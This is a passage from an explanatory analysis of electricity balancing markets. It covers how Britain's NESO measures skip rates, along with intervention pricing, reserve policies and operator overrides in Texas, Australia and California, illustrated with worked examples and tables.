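The definition came from LCP Delta, a consultancy that National Grid ESO had hired in October 2023 to review skip rates independently. Its report appeared in December 2024, and NESO began publishing daily figures that month, after adding exclusions for units behind network limits.

NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) treats each five-minute period separately, and bids separately from offers. The calculation has three steps:

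1. NESO adds up the volume it accepted, in MWh.
2. It ranks all the available volume by price and takes the best-priced units until they reach the same total. These units are in merit.
3. Any in-merit volume that it did not accept is skipped volume.

NESO then calculates two rates from the same skipped volume:

- All Balancing Mechanism skip rate = skipped volume ÷ all accepted volume
- Post System Action skip rate = skipped volume ÷ volume accepted for energy balancing

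The second rate, which NESO uses as its headline figure, excludes instructions that operators gave for system reasons, such as relieving an overloaded line.

The result depends heavily on which units count as available. Suppose NESO accepts 50 MWh of offers in five minutes (600 MW) from the following list.

| Unit | Offer per MWh | Available | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | £10 | 10 MWh | 0 |
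| Battery behind a full line | £60 | 10 MWh | 0 |
| Idle gas plant that needs an hour's notice | £70 | 10 MWh | 0 |
| Gas plant that NESO has just told to reduce output | £75 | 10 MWh | 0 |
| Battery with no restrictions | £80 | 10 MWh | 0 |
| Running gas plant | £100 | 40 MWh | 40 MWh |
| Running gas plant, raised to support voltage | £150 | 10 MWh | 10 MWh |

Based on price alone, the operator should have taken the first five units, but it took none of them. NESO then applies five cumulative stages of exclusions.

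| Stage | What NESO excludes | Skipped volume | All Balancing Mechanism rate | Post System Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 50 MWh | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | Offers from wind farms | 40 MWh | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | Units that would worsen an active network constraint, and idle units with very long notice or minimum running times | 30 MWh | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | Instructions that the control room has marked as given for system reasons | 30 MWh | 60% | 75% |
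| 4 | Volume that would reverse an instruction already given | 20 MWh | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | Idle units that need 31 minutes or more, and pumped-storage plants that would have to switch directly between pumping and generating | 10 MWh | 20% | 25% |

At stage 3 the voltage instruction is removed from the second rate's denominator but not the first's, so the two rates start to differ. By stage 5 only the unrestricted battery counts as skipped. The skip rate for the same five minutes can therefore be reported as 100% or 20%, and the owners' older figures of 80% and 90% are not comparable with NESO's. Modo Energy's *Skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism* (2025) put the battery volume skipped nationally in January 2025 at between 56 and 213 GWh, depending on the stage chosen.

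Even the stage 5 rate includes some sensible decisions. NESO does not check how much charge a battery had, so passing over the last battery in the example would count as a skip even if it was nearly empty. The calculation also leaves out how quickly units can change output and whether a unit was providing frequency response, a fast service that corrects small imbalances. Each five-minute period is assessed separately, so accepting a slightly worse price now to save money over the day adds to the rate.

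The skip rate also does not measure the extra cost. In the example, using gas at £100 instead of the battery at £80 costs an extra £200. If the battery's price had been £99, the extra cost would have been £10, but the skip rate would have been the same.

### What the Open Balancing Platform automated

NESO's predecessor launched the Open Balancing Platform in December 2023. The software works out the best combination of batteries and small units for a given need, and an operator can then send hundreds of instructions with one command. NESO's *Skip rates* compares daily averages for the last quarter of 2023 with those for the first quarter of 2025.

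| Type of unit | Change in energy dispatched | Change in number of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | +425% | +1,347% |
| Small units | +31% | +72% |

The number of battery instructions grew much faster than the energy they moved, so the average instruction moved nearly two thirds less energy than before. Operators had probably been reserving their limited time for larger instructions, and bulk dispatch made the small ones worth sending. Growth in the battery fleet also contributed, though the fleet grew far less than fivefold in that time.

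Dyke reports in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, an average of almost five a minute. Nobody could choose and send that many individually, so at this volume operators set the requirement and approve actions in batches.

It is hard to tell how much the platform reduced skips, because NESO has no comparable skip rates from before December 2024, when the platform had already been running for a year. NESO's investigation of the causes of skips covered the platform's own solutions as well as operators' choices, so automation does not rule out skips, and a skip is not always an override.

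### Skip rates in 2025 and 2026

The headline rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December. It averaged 39% over the year, according to Modo Energy's *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026). From January to May 2026 it stayed between 29% and 31%, which NESO (2026) attributed to better control-room tools. It then rose to 35% in June and 39% in July. The average for the first half of 2026 was 31%, just missing NESO's target of 30%.

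The July figures differ greatly by technology, as NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) sets out.

| Technology | Skip rate, July 2025 | Skip rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 44% | 44% |
| Large gas plants (combined cycle) | 38% | 26% |
| Small gas engines | 52% | 47% |
| Pumped storage | 77% | 49% |
| Biomass | 37% | 17% |
| Wind | 43% | 20% |
| All units | 42% | 39% |

Batteries made up 30% of all skipped energy in July 2025 and 69% a year later. Their own skip rate stayed at about 44%, because the energy they offered at a good enough price and the part of it that was skipped both nearly tripled, from 138 to 374 GWh and from 61 to 166 GWh. The July 2026 rate was higher than the 38% that ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reported for the first half of 2026, which was down from 49% in the first half of 2025.

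Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) is more critical. It found that batteries submitted more than twice as much offer volume in summer 2026 as in the previous summer, but NESO accepted almost exactly the same volume in both. Batteries earned an annualised £64,000 per MW in both summers, although gas prices were about 50% higher in 2026.

NESO's figures imply that it accepted about 208 GWh of in-merit battery energy in July 2026, up from 77 GWh a year earlier. This is compatible with Modo's account if most of the growth was in bids, which Modo's comparison leaves out. Bids made up 263 of the 374 GWh that month, so NESO was mainly using batteries to absorb surplus power. A battery owner hoping to sell stored energy at high summer prices could reasonably see no improvement.

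NESO suggests that operators committed slower plants early to be sure of having enough supply, kept batteries back for late changes, and then needed the batteries less than expected when conditions changed. Texas operators order slow units on out of the same caution. This caution may be justified on a given day, but it also means that the most flexible units lose business because operators hold them back.

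The skip rate can also mislead because it can rise while the volume skipped falls. Between June and July 2026, the rate for offers rose from 34% to 38%, although skipped offers fell from 101 to 85 GWh. The need for energy balancing had fallen faster than the skipped volume, which reduced the rate's denominator.

The British percentages are much higher than the 0.41% of load that ran under exceptional dispatch in California, but they are not directly comparable because the Balancing Mechanism handles only corrections to owners' plans. The 241 GWh that NESO skipped in July averages about 320 MW, while demand that month ranged from 12,900 to 31,000 MW. The British data provide a price comparison for every five-minute period, including those in which the operator had no recommendation to reject. None of the US grid operators' counts covers choices made without a recommendation.

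### What operators still decide

The Open Balancing Platform instructs only batteries and small units. Operators still choose between a group of batteries and a large gas plant, and they decide whether to start a slow plant hours ahead, how to maintain voltage, and how much flexible capacity to hold back. NESO expects the platform to replace its older systems by 2027.

Operators should get better information about batteries under rules that Ofgem, the energy regulator, approved in October 2025. The rules require owners to report how much energy each battery can deliver or absorb. The deadline is November 5, 2026. Texas operators have also had trouble because they lacked this data. Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, expects further progress to be harder because the easy improvements are largely done.

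The most difficult decisions concern batteries behind a transmission line that is already full. If a battery there sells its energy, NESO has to reduce its output because the line cannot carry the power. The battery keeps its charge and can sell the same energy again in the next half-hour. Ofgem's *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026) covers this practice, which NESO describes as rational for the owner but unhelpful to the system.

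Suppose a line will be full for three hours, and a battery behind it plans to export its entire 25 MWh charge in the next half-hour, which would exceed the line's capacity by 25 MWh. The battery offers to pay £60 per MWh to stay off, and a gas plant behind the same line offers to pay £50 per MWh to reduce output. Replacement power on the other side costs £100 per MWh. Because the battery's bid is higher, it comes first in merit order every time.

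| Over three hours | Operator accepts the battery's bid every half-hour | Operator accepts the gas plant's bid once |
|---|---|---|
| Energy turned down | 150 MWh | 25 MWh |
| NESO receives | £9,000 | £1,250 |
| Replacement power | £15,000 | £2,500 |
| Net cost to NESO | £6,000 | £1,250 |

In the second case, the battery exports its energy in the first half-hour and has nothing left to sell until it recharges. The operator saves £4,750 by ignoring the better bid, and NESO records a skip. In the first case, if the owner sold the energy at £80 each time, it makes £3,000 and still has a full battery. Critchley (2026) explains in *UK* that a licence condition limits excessive profits from such bids but does not stop the repeated sales.

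The argument about batteries has partly reversed as a result. In 2024 battery owners complained that operators ignored them, but in 2026 the trade union Prospect complained that consumers paid the owners too much. Both complaints can be fair, because batteries on one side of a congested transmission line can be underused while those on the other side are overpaid.

NESO has agreed a separate method for measuring skips behind network limits, but had not started reporting the results as of August 2026. It has also consulted on new rules for these batteries, and the consultation closed on November 26. One option is to turn down generation before storage, and another is to limit how many times a battery can cycle during a constraint. Under either option, operators would follow a standing instruction instead of judging each case as they do now.

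## How interventions change prices, and attempts to correct them

An order to one power station can change the price that all the others receive. Uplift totals do not include this effect. In the three-unit market, starting C halves the price when demand is 520 MW but does not change it at 700 MW, because at that level B supplies the next megawatt whether C is on or off.

| For one hour, with demand of 520 MW | Software's solution | After the operator starts C |
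|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 500 MW | 420 MW |
| Output of B | 20 MW | 0 MW |
| Output of C | 0 MW | 100 MW |
| Price | $40 per MWh | $20 per MWh |
| Production cost | $10,800 | $17,400 |
| Energy at the market price | $20,800 | $10,400 |
| Make-whole payment to C | $0 | $7,000 |
| Consumers' bill, uplift included | $20,800 | $17,400 |
| Profit of A | $10,000 | $0 |

C's output pushes B out of the market and leaves A with spare capacity, so A sets the price. Consumers pay $3,400 less, even after covering C's uplift, but the power costs $6,600 more to produce. A's owner loses $10,000 of profit, which equals the consumers' saving plus the extra production cost.

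Market monitors object to interventions partly because of this effect. The *2024 State of the Market Report* for Texas argues that out-of-market actions interfere with the price signals that guide short-term behaviour and long-term investment. The reasoning is that an order adds supply and lowers the price, which gives owners less reason to start plants or build new ones, so operators then have to intervene more often. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

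### How far orders lower the price

In the example, C lowers the price only while demand is between 500 and 600 MW. Below that range A sets the price with or without C, and from 600 to 800 MW B does. A market with more than a thousand units has many more price steps, so an order will often move the price a little. Close to a shortage the steps are steep, and the same 100 MW can move the price far more.

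ERCOT publishes what amounts to an estimate of the effect. When it takes certain reliability actions, it adds an amount to the real-time price that is meant to restore the price that would have applied without them. Potomac Economics lists this adder by year:

| Year | Hours with an adder | Average in those hours | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 161 | $0.62 per MWh | $0.01 per MWh |
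| 2021 | 891 | $565.82 per MWh | $70.52 per MWh |
| 2022 | 1,664 | $9.84 per MWh | $2.18 per MWh |
| 2023 | 813 | $10.23 per MWh | $1.03 per MWh |
| 2024 | 837 | $2.53 per MWh | $0.24 per MWh |

The 2021 figure is almost certainly due to Winter Storm Uri. In 2024 the adder was less than 1% of the average energy price of $32, and part of it came from programs that pay customers to use less power. Orders lower the price in Texas, but by this measure the effect is small in an ordinary year.

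Orders can also lower prices by adding to reserves. Until December 2025, ERCOT raised the price when reserves ran low, using a formula called the operating reserve demand curve. In principle, the increase equals the probability of having to cut off customers times the value of the power they would lose. If that probability is 0.5% and customers value lost power at $10,000 per MWh, the price rises by $50 per MWh. If C's spare capacity halves the probability, the price rises by only $25.

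McDonald reports that these scarcity payments fell from an average of $6.94 per MWh in 2022 to $0.02 in 2025, the lowest since ERCOT introduced the curve, and argues that excess reserves hold energy prices down. But most of the growth in reserves came from new solar plants and batteries, which would have lowered prices whatever operators did.

### Whether lower prices discourage owners

The owner of B covers the cost of running at a price of $40 but loses money on every megawatt-hour at $20. An owner who expects the operator to start C will therefore leave B off.

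There is some evidence of this behaviour in Texas. Potomac Economics found that in 2024 one large supplier was still starting its own units less than in the past, and thought ERCOT's reliability commitments were the likely reason. However, the old 50% claw-back had given owners another reason to wait for an order.

Prices should strongly affect investment in Texas, where new plants depend heavily on the high prices that come with shortages. Potomac Economics calculated in its *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) Report* (2024) that a new peaking plant's margin in 2023, a year of high prices, was more than double the cost of entering the market. Investors would have much less reason to build if such prices disappeared.

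Yet about 14,000 MW of new capacity opened in 2024, while energy prices fell by half. This included 7,500 MW of solar and 5,000 MW of batteries, but only 500 MW of combustion turbines. The mix partly fits the monitor's argument, because a rarely used gas plant depends more on shortage prices than a battery, which can profit from ordinary daily price swings. But it is weak evidence, because developers committed to most of these projects well before 2024 and had reasons other than the shortage price to build them.

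### Whether one intervention leads to another

The last step of the argument, that low prices cause interventions, has the weakest support. If it were right, ERCOT's reliability commitments should have risen as scarcity payments shrank. They fell by about three quarters between 2022 and 2024, probably because new supply reduced both shortages and the need for commitments.

Commitments more than doubled in 2025 while scarcity payments fell again, which is consistent with the argument. But operators issued most of those orders to manage congestion, and a higher price across Texas would have done little to bring the right unit online behind a particular line.

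The feedback is more plausible over a single evening than over several years. If B stays off because solar power is cheap and the operator is expected to start C, the operator may have to start B as well. Part of this happened in Texas in 2024, when solar power lowered prices and fewer gas plants started voluntarily.

### Extra capacity as insurance

Operators reply that extra capacity is insurance against blackouts. ERCOT's *Grid Insights Energy Only Wholesale Market* (2025) describes reserves of 6,500 MW as a healthy cushion, below which ERCOT starts to use its reserve services and other tools. By the monitor's measure, reserves were below that level for most of each year from 2016 to 2022, but for only 106 hours in 2025.

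Whether the order to start C is worth its cost depends on the risk of an outage. In the 520 MW example, starting C adds $6,600 to production cost. If customers value lost power at $10,000 per MWh, the order is justified when it prevents an expected loss of at least 0.66 MWh, for instance by removing a 1% chance of cutting off 66 MW for an hour. The risk is too low to justify the order on a calm spring night, but the benefit could far exceed the cost during a severe freeze.

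Potomac Economics, the market monitor, simulated this risk using past supply and demand and found that ERCOT could buy much less of two reserve products and still keep the chance of cutting off customers at 5% a year. The monitor acknowledged that the simulation left out transmission problems and some sudden failures. More seriously, it argued that ERCOT's method buys too much reserve in most hours but fails to allow for plant failures and extremely volatile weather.

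The monitor also concedes, in the operators' favor, that batteries would be of limited use in a freeze lasting several days if they ran down at the start.

An operator can be right to start C even though the order distorts the price. ERCOT and the Australian market operator have both tried to correct the price separately, so that operators can intervene without removing the signal that power is scarce.

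### ERCOT's price adder and offer floor

ERCOT's correction is called the real-time reliability deployment price adder. Applied to the 520 MW example, it works like this:

1. The operator starts C, and the dispatch software arrives at a price of $20.
2. ERCOT estimates the price that would have applied without the order, which is $40.
3. ERCOT adds the $20 difference to the price.

A then earns $8,400 instead of nothing. C receives $4,000 from the market, so its make-whole payment falls from $7,000 to $5,000. The bill for consumers is less welcome:

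| For one hour, with demand of 520 MW | No order | Order, price not corrected | Order, price corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 per MWh | $20 per MWh | $40 per MWh |
| Energy at the market price | $20,800 | $10,400 | $20,800 |
| Make-whole payment to C | $0 | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Consumers' bill | $20,800 | $17,400 | $25,800 |
| Profit of A | $10,000 | $0 | $8,400 |

Consumers pay $8,400 more with the correction than without it, and the extra money all goes to A. They benefit only if the higher price later leads someone to build or start a plant that makes such orders unnecessary.

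The adder deals with the 100 MW that C has to produce at its minimum load. For output above that level, ERCOT sets a floor of $250 per MWh on the offers of units it has ordered on. Suppose C can produce up to 300 MW and demand rises to 950 MW. A and B are both at full output, so C has to supply the last 150 MW. The floor raises the price to $250, from the $90 that C's cost would otherwise have set.

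The higher price is reasonable because it signals the shortage to owners, which a price of $90 would not do. A and B can supply only 800 MW between them, so the market would have been 150 MW short without the operator's order.

A floor can also be too high, because the software then leaves C at its minimum and dispatches other expensive resources, even when C is the cheapest one left. ERCOT's board lowered the floor to $250 on a proposal from the monitor, even though the monitor complains about suppressed prices. The proposal also ends owners' right to opt out of an order, but ERCOT had not finished implementing that change as of May 2025.

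### Australia's second dispatch run

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs Australia's National Electricity Market, which covers Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania. If the market does not keep the system reliable and secure, AEMO can issue a direction to a power station or activate emergency reserves.

For some of these actions AEMO uses intervention pricing, which recalculates the dispatch as if it had not intervened. AEMO's *Guide to Intervention Pricing* (2025) sets out the procedure:

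1. AEMO announces the intervention in a notice to the market.
2. The dispatch software makes two runs in parallel.
3. One run includes the intervention and gives every unit its output.
4. The other run leaves the intervention out and sets the prices, which apply in all five regions.
5. Intervention pricing ends when the direction or the use of emergency reserves ends.

| At 520 MW of demand | Run with the intervention | Run without it |
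|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 420 MW | 500 MW |
| Output of B | 0 MW | 20 MW |
| Output of C | 100 MW | 0 MW |
| Price | $20 per MWh | $40 per MWh |
| What AEMO uses it for | Instructions | Prices |

The price is $40, but A is allowed to produce only 420 MW, so it loses the profit on 80 MW, or $1,600 an hour. AEMO compensates units for such losses, but only if the amount for the whole intervention is at least $5,000. A's owner would get nothing for a two-hour direction, because the loss would be only $3,200, but would get $6,400 for a four-hour one.

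C's owner can receive more than a make-whole payment. According to AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2026* (2026), a unit directed to supply energy first receives the 90th percentile of market prices over the previous 12 months. If that price were $120, C would receive $12,000 for energy that cost $9,000 to produce. Its owner can claim more if the standard rate does not cover the unit's costs.

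The run without the intervention is meant to stop prices from falling, but it can lower them instead. For several hours in early May 2019, it gave strongly negative prices, lower than those from the run that included the extra supply.

### Why directions for system strength no longer change the price

AEMO issues most of its security directions in South Australia, mainly in response to a shortage of synchronous generators, which are large machines that spin in step with the grid's frequency. These generators help keep voltage stable after a fault, a contribution known as system strength. Wind farms, solar plants and batteries connect through power electronics and generally provide less of it, so AEMO has directed gas plants to run even when the state had plenty of cheaper power.

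At first AEMO applied intervention pricing to these directions. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, decided to end this in December 2019. In AEMC's *Application of the RRN test to the RERT* (2019), the rule depends on what the intervention is for:

| What AEMO needs | Intervention pricing? |
|---|---|
| Energy, or reserves that control frequency | Yes |
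| A direct substitute for either | Yes |
| Energy or frequency reserves in a local area that includes the region's pricing point | Yes |
| Energy or frequency reserves in a local area cut off from that point | No |
| System strength, voltage control or inertia | No |

A state's pricing point is usually near its capital. Under the old rule, the test was whether directing a plant at that point would have solved the problem. For system strength, this tended to be true in South Australia but could easily be false in New South Wales or Queensland. In that case, the same kind of order would have affected prices in one state but not in another.

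The AEMC objected mainly that intervention pricing sent investors the wrong signal. System strength has no market price, so the method raised the price of energy when energy was not scarce. A developer might respond by building a plant that supplies energy but no system strength, which would leave the problem unsolved. The higher prices also affected the other four regions.

The AEMC added that the pricing run modelled a system AEMO would never allow. If C is running to support the voltage, the $40 price comes from a dispatch without that support. This is a strong argument, and it applies to any correction that removes a unit the grid physically needs.

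Three of the seven submissions on the draft rule called for intervention pricing to apply in every case. Two others raised the concern that without it AEMO would have to issue more directions, because lower prices would lead more gas plants to shut down. The AEMC accepted that this might happen but said nobody could predict how often, since it depended on each owner's contracts. It expected any rise in compensation to be about a tenth of the saving from lower energy prices.

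The 520 MW example gives a similar result with a smaller margin. Dropping the correction saves consumers $10,400 on energy and adds $2,000 to C's make-whole payment. But the saving comes mostly from A's owner, who under the Australian rules also loses the right to compensation for being dispatched differently, so owners had reason to object even if the old method gave the wrong price signal.

### South Australian directions in 2026

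AEMO issued 287 security directions in South Australia in the year to June 2025, down from 427 the year before, according to AEMC's *NEM Reliability & Security Report FY2025* (2026). It issued only eight in other states. The report attributes the drop to years of rule changes and technical work, the first stage of a new transmission link to New South Wales, and four synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that support the grid as a generator does but produce no energy.

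South Australia still needed gas plants after the condensers began operating. AEMO had required at least two synchronous generators to run, so that one would remain if the other failed. In the third quarter of 2025 it reduced the minimum to one large generator, as long as all four condensers are in service and the state is connected to the rest of the market. AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q3 2025* (2025) links the change to a record that September, when renewable sources briefly supplied 98.7% of the state's generation.

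By early 2026 AEMO had almost stopped using directions for voltage control. They were in force for just 1% of five-minute intervals in the first quarter. Gas plants still ran for this purpose more than half the time, nearly always under contracts that AEMO had signed in advance:

| Gas plants running for voltage control | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intervals | 61% | 54% |
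| Share of intervals with two or more units | 47% | 29% |
| Average output | 45 MW | 36 MW |
| Share of the state's gas-fired output | 16% | 19% |

The cost has fallen much less than the number of directions. Contracts and directions for voltage control cost an estimated A$19.4 million in the first quarter of 2026. A year earlier, AEMO estimated its total cost of managing the system at A$40.8 million, of which A$19.1 million was for emergency reserves. That left about A$21.7 million for everything else, including voltage control, so the cost of voltage control fell by at most about 11%. The 2026 cost was roughly A$250 per megawatt-hour the gas plants produced for voltage control, compared with an average market price of A$88 in the state.

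The drop in directions is therefore weak evidence on whether the AEMC was right to remove intervention pricing. The condensers, the new line and the contracts all came after the rule change, and any of them could have offset an increase in directions caused by lower prices.

AEMO has begun to direct batteries for a different reason. On sunny days with low demand, rooftop solar can supply so much of South Australia's power that too little demand remains on the transmission system to operate it safely. AEMO's *Directions to SA Generators* covers six days of such orders in November and December 2025, and three more days followed by March 2026. In the 2026 cases, AEMO ordered a battery to discharge to a low level and stay there so that it could absorb power if a large block of demand suddenly disconnected.

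Further transmission may also help. AEMO expects the second stage of the link to New South Wales to be energised in the fourth quarter of 2026 and, if conditions allow, to reach full capacity a year later (*System security and reliability in relation to Project EnergyConnect*, 2026). The one-generator rule does not apply when South Australia is cut off, and a stronger link should make that less likely.

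### When operators hold reserves back

Operators can also make prices too high by keeping capacity away from the dispatch software. In June 2023, ERCOT introduced the ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service, a reserve that must respond within ten minutes. Energy Connects' *Texas to Revisit Power-Reserve Policies After Grid Watchdog’s Concerns* describes it as ERCOT's first new service of this kind in more than two decades.

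According to Potomac Economics, the new service raised prices because it almost doubled the ten-minute reserve that ERCOT bought, the dispatch software could not use this capacity until an operator released it by hand, and ERCOT did not release it effectively when the software was about to run short of capacity. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the change left cheap generation idle on hot summer days.

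Suppose demand in the three-unit market is 700 MW, C is off, and B must hold 150 MW of its 300 MW in reserve. The software can use only 650 MW, so it calculates a shortage of 50 MW. If the shortage price is $1,000 per MWh, consumers' energy bill for the hour is $700,000. If the operator releases 50 MW from B's reserve, the price is $40 per MWh and the bill is $28,000. B can produce the missing 50 MW in both cases. CAISO's conformance limiter deals with a similar artificial shortage.

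The monitor first estimated the excess cost at more than $8 billion for three months. The *2023 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (McDonald, 2024) put it at more than $12 billion for June to December 2023 and concluded that the service had doubled real-time energy prices in that period. For comparison, all the energy in the real-time market that year was worth $30 billion.

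### ERCOT's answer

ERCOT disputed the estimate, saying that the analysis ignored other factors and did not represent the cost to consumers (Insurance Journal, *Texas Got Early Warnings About Costly Grid Policy, Records Show*, 2024), but the monitor stood by its work.

ERCOT was largely right about the cost to consumers. Only a small part of the energy sold in Texas settles at real-time prices, and Potomac Economics later wrote that most consumers are not directly exposed to them. Texans therefore did not pay an extra $12 billion in bills that year. Some of it may still have reached them later, because retailers consider real-time prices when they offer new contracts.

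ERCOT's case is weaker on the other factors. Aurora, a consultancy, argued in a press release that extreme heat and power station outages were the main cause of the price spikes. Both mattered, but they do not rule out the monitor's explanation, because holding back capacity raises prices most when supply is already tight. In the three-unit market, for example, B's 150 MW of reserve causes no shortage until demand passes 650 MW.

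The monitor's best evidence is the scarcity payment from the operating reserve demand curve. If Texas had been short of reserves in 2023, that payment should have been high, as it was in 2022. It averaged $1.27 per MWh, less than a fifth of the 2022 figure, so ERCOT's own measure of reserves mostly did not show the shortage that energy prices implied.

Prices in 2024 offer a rough check on the estimate. The average energy price without adders fell by 52%, from about $67 to $32 per MWh. Gas became 14% cheaper, which alone would have lowered the price to about $57. The remaining $25 drop, multiplied by 2023 demand of about 445 million MWh, comes to roughly $11 billion. Milder weather and new supply also lowered prices in 2024, so part of that sum was not due to the reserves. An effect of several billion dollars therefore looks credible, but this calculation cannot confirm the $12 billion estimate.

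The episode also complicates the argument about investment because, according to the monitor, the high margin for new peaking plants in 2023 came largely from this reserve service. If so, the incentive to build was partly an unintended result of control-room practice, and an investor who relied on it would have been disappointed a year later.

### What changed after 2023

A member of the Public Utility Commission of Texas promised a "true reevaluation" of how ERCOT bought reserves. The excess cost fell to just under $1 billion in 2024, but Potomac Economics, the market monitor, attributed the fall to less extreme summer heat and more solar and battery capacity. ERCOT was still using the deployment practices that the monitor had criticised.

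The larger change was the joint scheduling of energy and reserves, which ERCOT (2025) moved up from mid-2026 to December 2025. Each reserve product now has a demand curve that gives the price of running short of it, and the software can now use reserves for energy without an operator releasing them first.

In the example with 700 MW of demand, suppose the curve values the reserve that B gives up at $60 per MWh.

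| For one hour, with 150 MW of reserve required from B | Operator holds the reserve | Operator releases 50 MW | Software schedules both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of B | 150 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Reserve left on B | 150 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Shortage the software calculates | 50 MW of energy | None | 50 MW of reserve |
| Price | $1,000 per MWh | $40 per MWh | $100 per MWh |

When energy and reserves are scheduled jointly, another megawatt of demand costs $40 to produce and uses up reserve worth $60, so the price is $100. If an operator releases the reserve manually, the dispatch is the same, but the price does not reflect that reserves have fallen below the requirement.

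The result now depends on the curves, which ERCOT designed to add up to something close to the old operating reserve demand curve. The monitor argues that this prevents each curve from reflecting how much its own product reduces the risk of a blackout. It wants every curve to fall to zero where more reserve would no longer reduce that risk. If the true value of B's reserve were $10, the price in the example should be $50.

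The redesign also changes how buying more reserve than ERCOT needs affects energy prices. In 2023 the extra purchases raised prices because the software could not use the reserved capacity for energy. In August 2026 McDonald made the opposite complaint, that inflated reserve targets bring surplus capacity online and tend to push energy prices down. The effect can differ now because the software can use that capacity for energy at a price. Shortage pricing under the new curves had been minimal as of August 2026.

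## Why overrides recur, and what has replaced them

Correcting the price doesn't remove the reason for an intervention. If operators start unit C every week to support the voltage, the grid operator can instead add the voltage requirement to the dispatch software. How well this works depends on why operators intervene.

### Five causes

| Cause | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical requirements missing from the model | Voltage support, or a second failure in New York City | A new constraint in the software |
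| Wrong data | A faulty meter, or a plan that lists a full battery as empty | Better measurement and reporting |
| Uncertain demand and renewable output | Solar output that falls faster than forecast | Reserves based on past forecast errors |
| Unit characteristics the software cannot represent | A pumped-storage plant that has to switch between pumping and generating | A more detailed model of the unit |
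| Operators' caution | Extra capacity beyond what the known risks justify | An agreed level of risk, or different incentives |

A single override can have several causes. An operator who adds 500 MW to the forecast might include 200 MW for an unrecorded outage, 200 MW for normal forecast error and 100 MW as a personal margin.

Caution is the hardest cause to measure because it can only be measured as what the other four causes don't explain. In this example, a monitor who considers 300 MW a reasonable allowance for forecast error would find no excess caution.

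### The incentive to be cautious

Control-room operators and the organization that runs the grid get the blame if customers lose power, but few customers notice the cost of keeping too much capacity online, because it is spread over all of them. Exceptional dispatch in California cost about $0.04 per MWh of load in 2025, or about two cents a month for a household that uses 500 kWh a month.

The test for whether starting C was worth its cost also applies to each extra megawatt. If c is the cost of keeping it available for an hour, V the value of a lost megawatt-hour and p the probability that customers will need it to avoid a power cut, it is worth its cost as long as

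p × V > c

If c is $10 and V is $10,000, operators should stop adding capacity when p falls to 0.1%. An operator who gives costs only a tenth of their proper weight will continue until p falls to 0.01%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, this raises the extra capacity from about 3,090 MW to 3,720 MW.

A tenfold bias therefore adds only about 20% to the capacity in this example. The increase would be larger with real forecast errors, which tend to include extreme values more often than a bell curve would. But a bias of this size would still be hard to tell from an honest disagreement about the risk.

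Some of the evidence fits the argument. After the 2021 storm, ERCOT's operators began ordering more units to run, and doing so earlier. However, the storm showed that the risk was greater than many people had thought, so a well-informed operator with no fear of blame might have done the same.

Other evidence suggests operators do not add as much capacity as they can. On one October morning in 2025, ERCOT's operators rejected about 3,400 MW of recommended start-ups. CAISO's operators made no adjustment in residual unit commitment on about half the days that year, although an adjustment would have cost them nothing personally.

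CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026) describes the closest thing to a test. In a pilot in early 2026, CAISO kept changes to the hour-ahead demand forecast to a minimum to learn what was driving them. The pilot ended in early March, but the changes stayed small until the first week of July, so habit had probably played a part in the routine additions of earlier years. Winter and spring are easier seasons, though, and in July operators again added up to 3,500 MW in peak hours.

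These tests are indirect because market data record operators' actions but not their fears. Interviews with control-room operators would provide more direct evidence, as would simulator exercises in which operators face the same forecast but different consequences for a power cut.

### Turning local needs into commitment constraints

A minimum online commitment constraint is the usual way to put a recurring local need into the software. It requires enough capacity to be running in a defined group of units:

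e₁H₁u₁ + e₂H₂u₂ + … + eₙHₙuₙ ≥ R

Hᵢ is the maximum output of unit i, and uᵢ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The factor eᵢ accounts for differences in how effective the units are, and R is the capacity the area needs online. The software then finds the cheapest combination of units that meets this requirement and all its other constraints.

Suppose the voltage problem in the three-unit market requires 150 MW of online capacity, and a fourth unit, D, could also provide it. D costs $110 per MWh, more than C, but has a minimum load of only 60 MW. C and D are equally effective, and demand is 700 MW.

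| For one hour | Operator starts C | Constraint leads the software to start D |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output of the unit | 300 MW | 150 MW |
| Minimum load | 100 MW | 60 MW |
| Cost at minimum load | $9,000 | $6,600 |
| Market revenue at $40 per MWh | $4,000 | $2,400 |
| Make-whole payment | $5,000 | $4,200 |
| Recorded as an override | Yes | No |

An operator comparing the two bids might well choose C because its energy is cheaper, but the software chooses D because it comes with a smaller amount of expensive energy. If the market price rose to $100, the software would already be running C, and the constraint would cost nothing.

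In this example, the override disappears from the count, but uplift falls by only $800 and the constraint does not raise the energy price. If an engineer sets R too high, the software will start an unnecessary unit every day without an operator's order.

### The flexible ramping product

CAISO introduced the flexible ramping product in November 2016 to deal with uncertainty in the real-time market. It reserves capacity that can change output quickly, so the software can allow for forecast errors without inflating the demand forecast.

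Suppose demand in the three-unit market is 640 MW and the forecast for the next five minutes is 670 MW. Past forecast errors suggest that demand could be 40 MW higher than forecast, so the market needs to be able to ramp up by 70 MW. B can increase its output by 50 MW in five minutes and A by 20 MW, but A is already at its maximum output.

| For one five-minute interval | Cheapest dispatch | With flexible ramping |
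|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 500 MW | 480 MW |
| Output of B | 140 MW | 160 MW |
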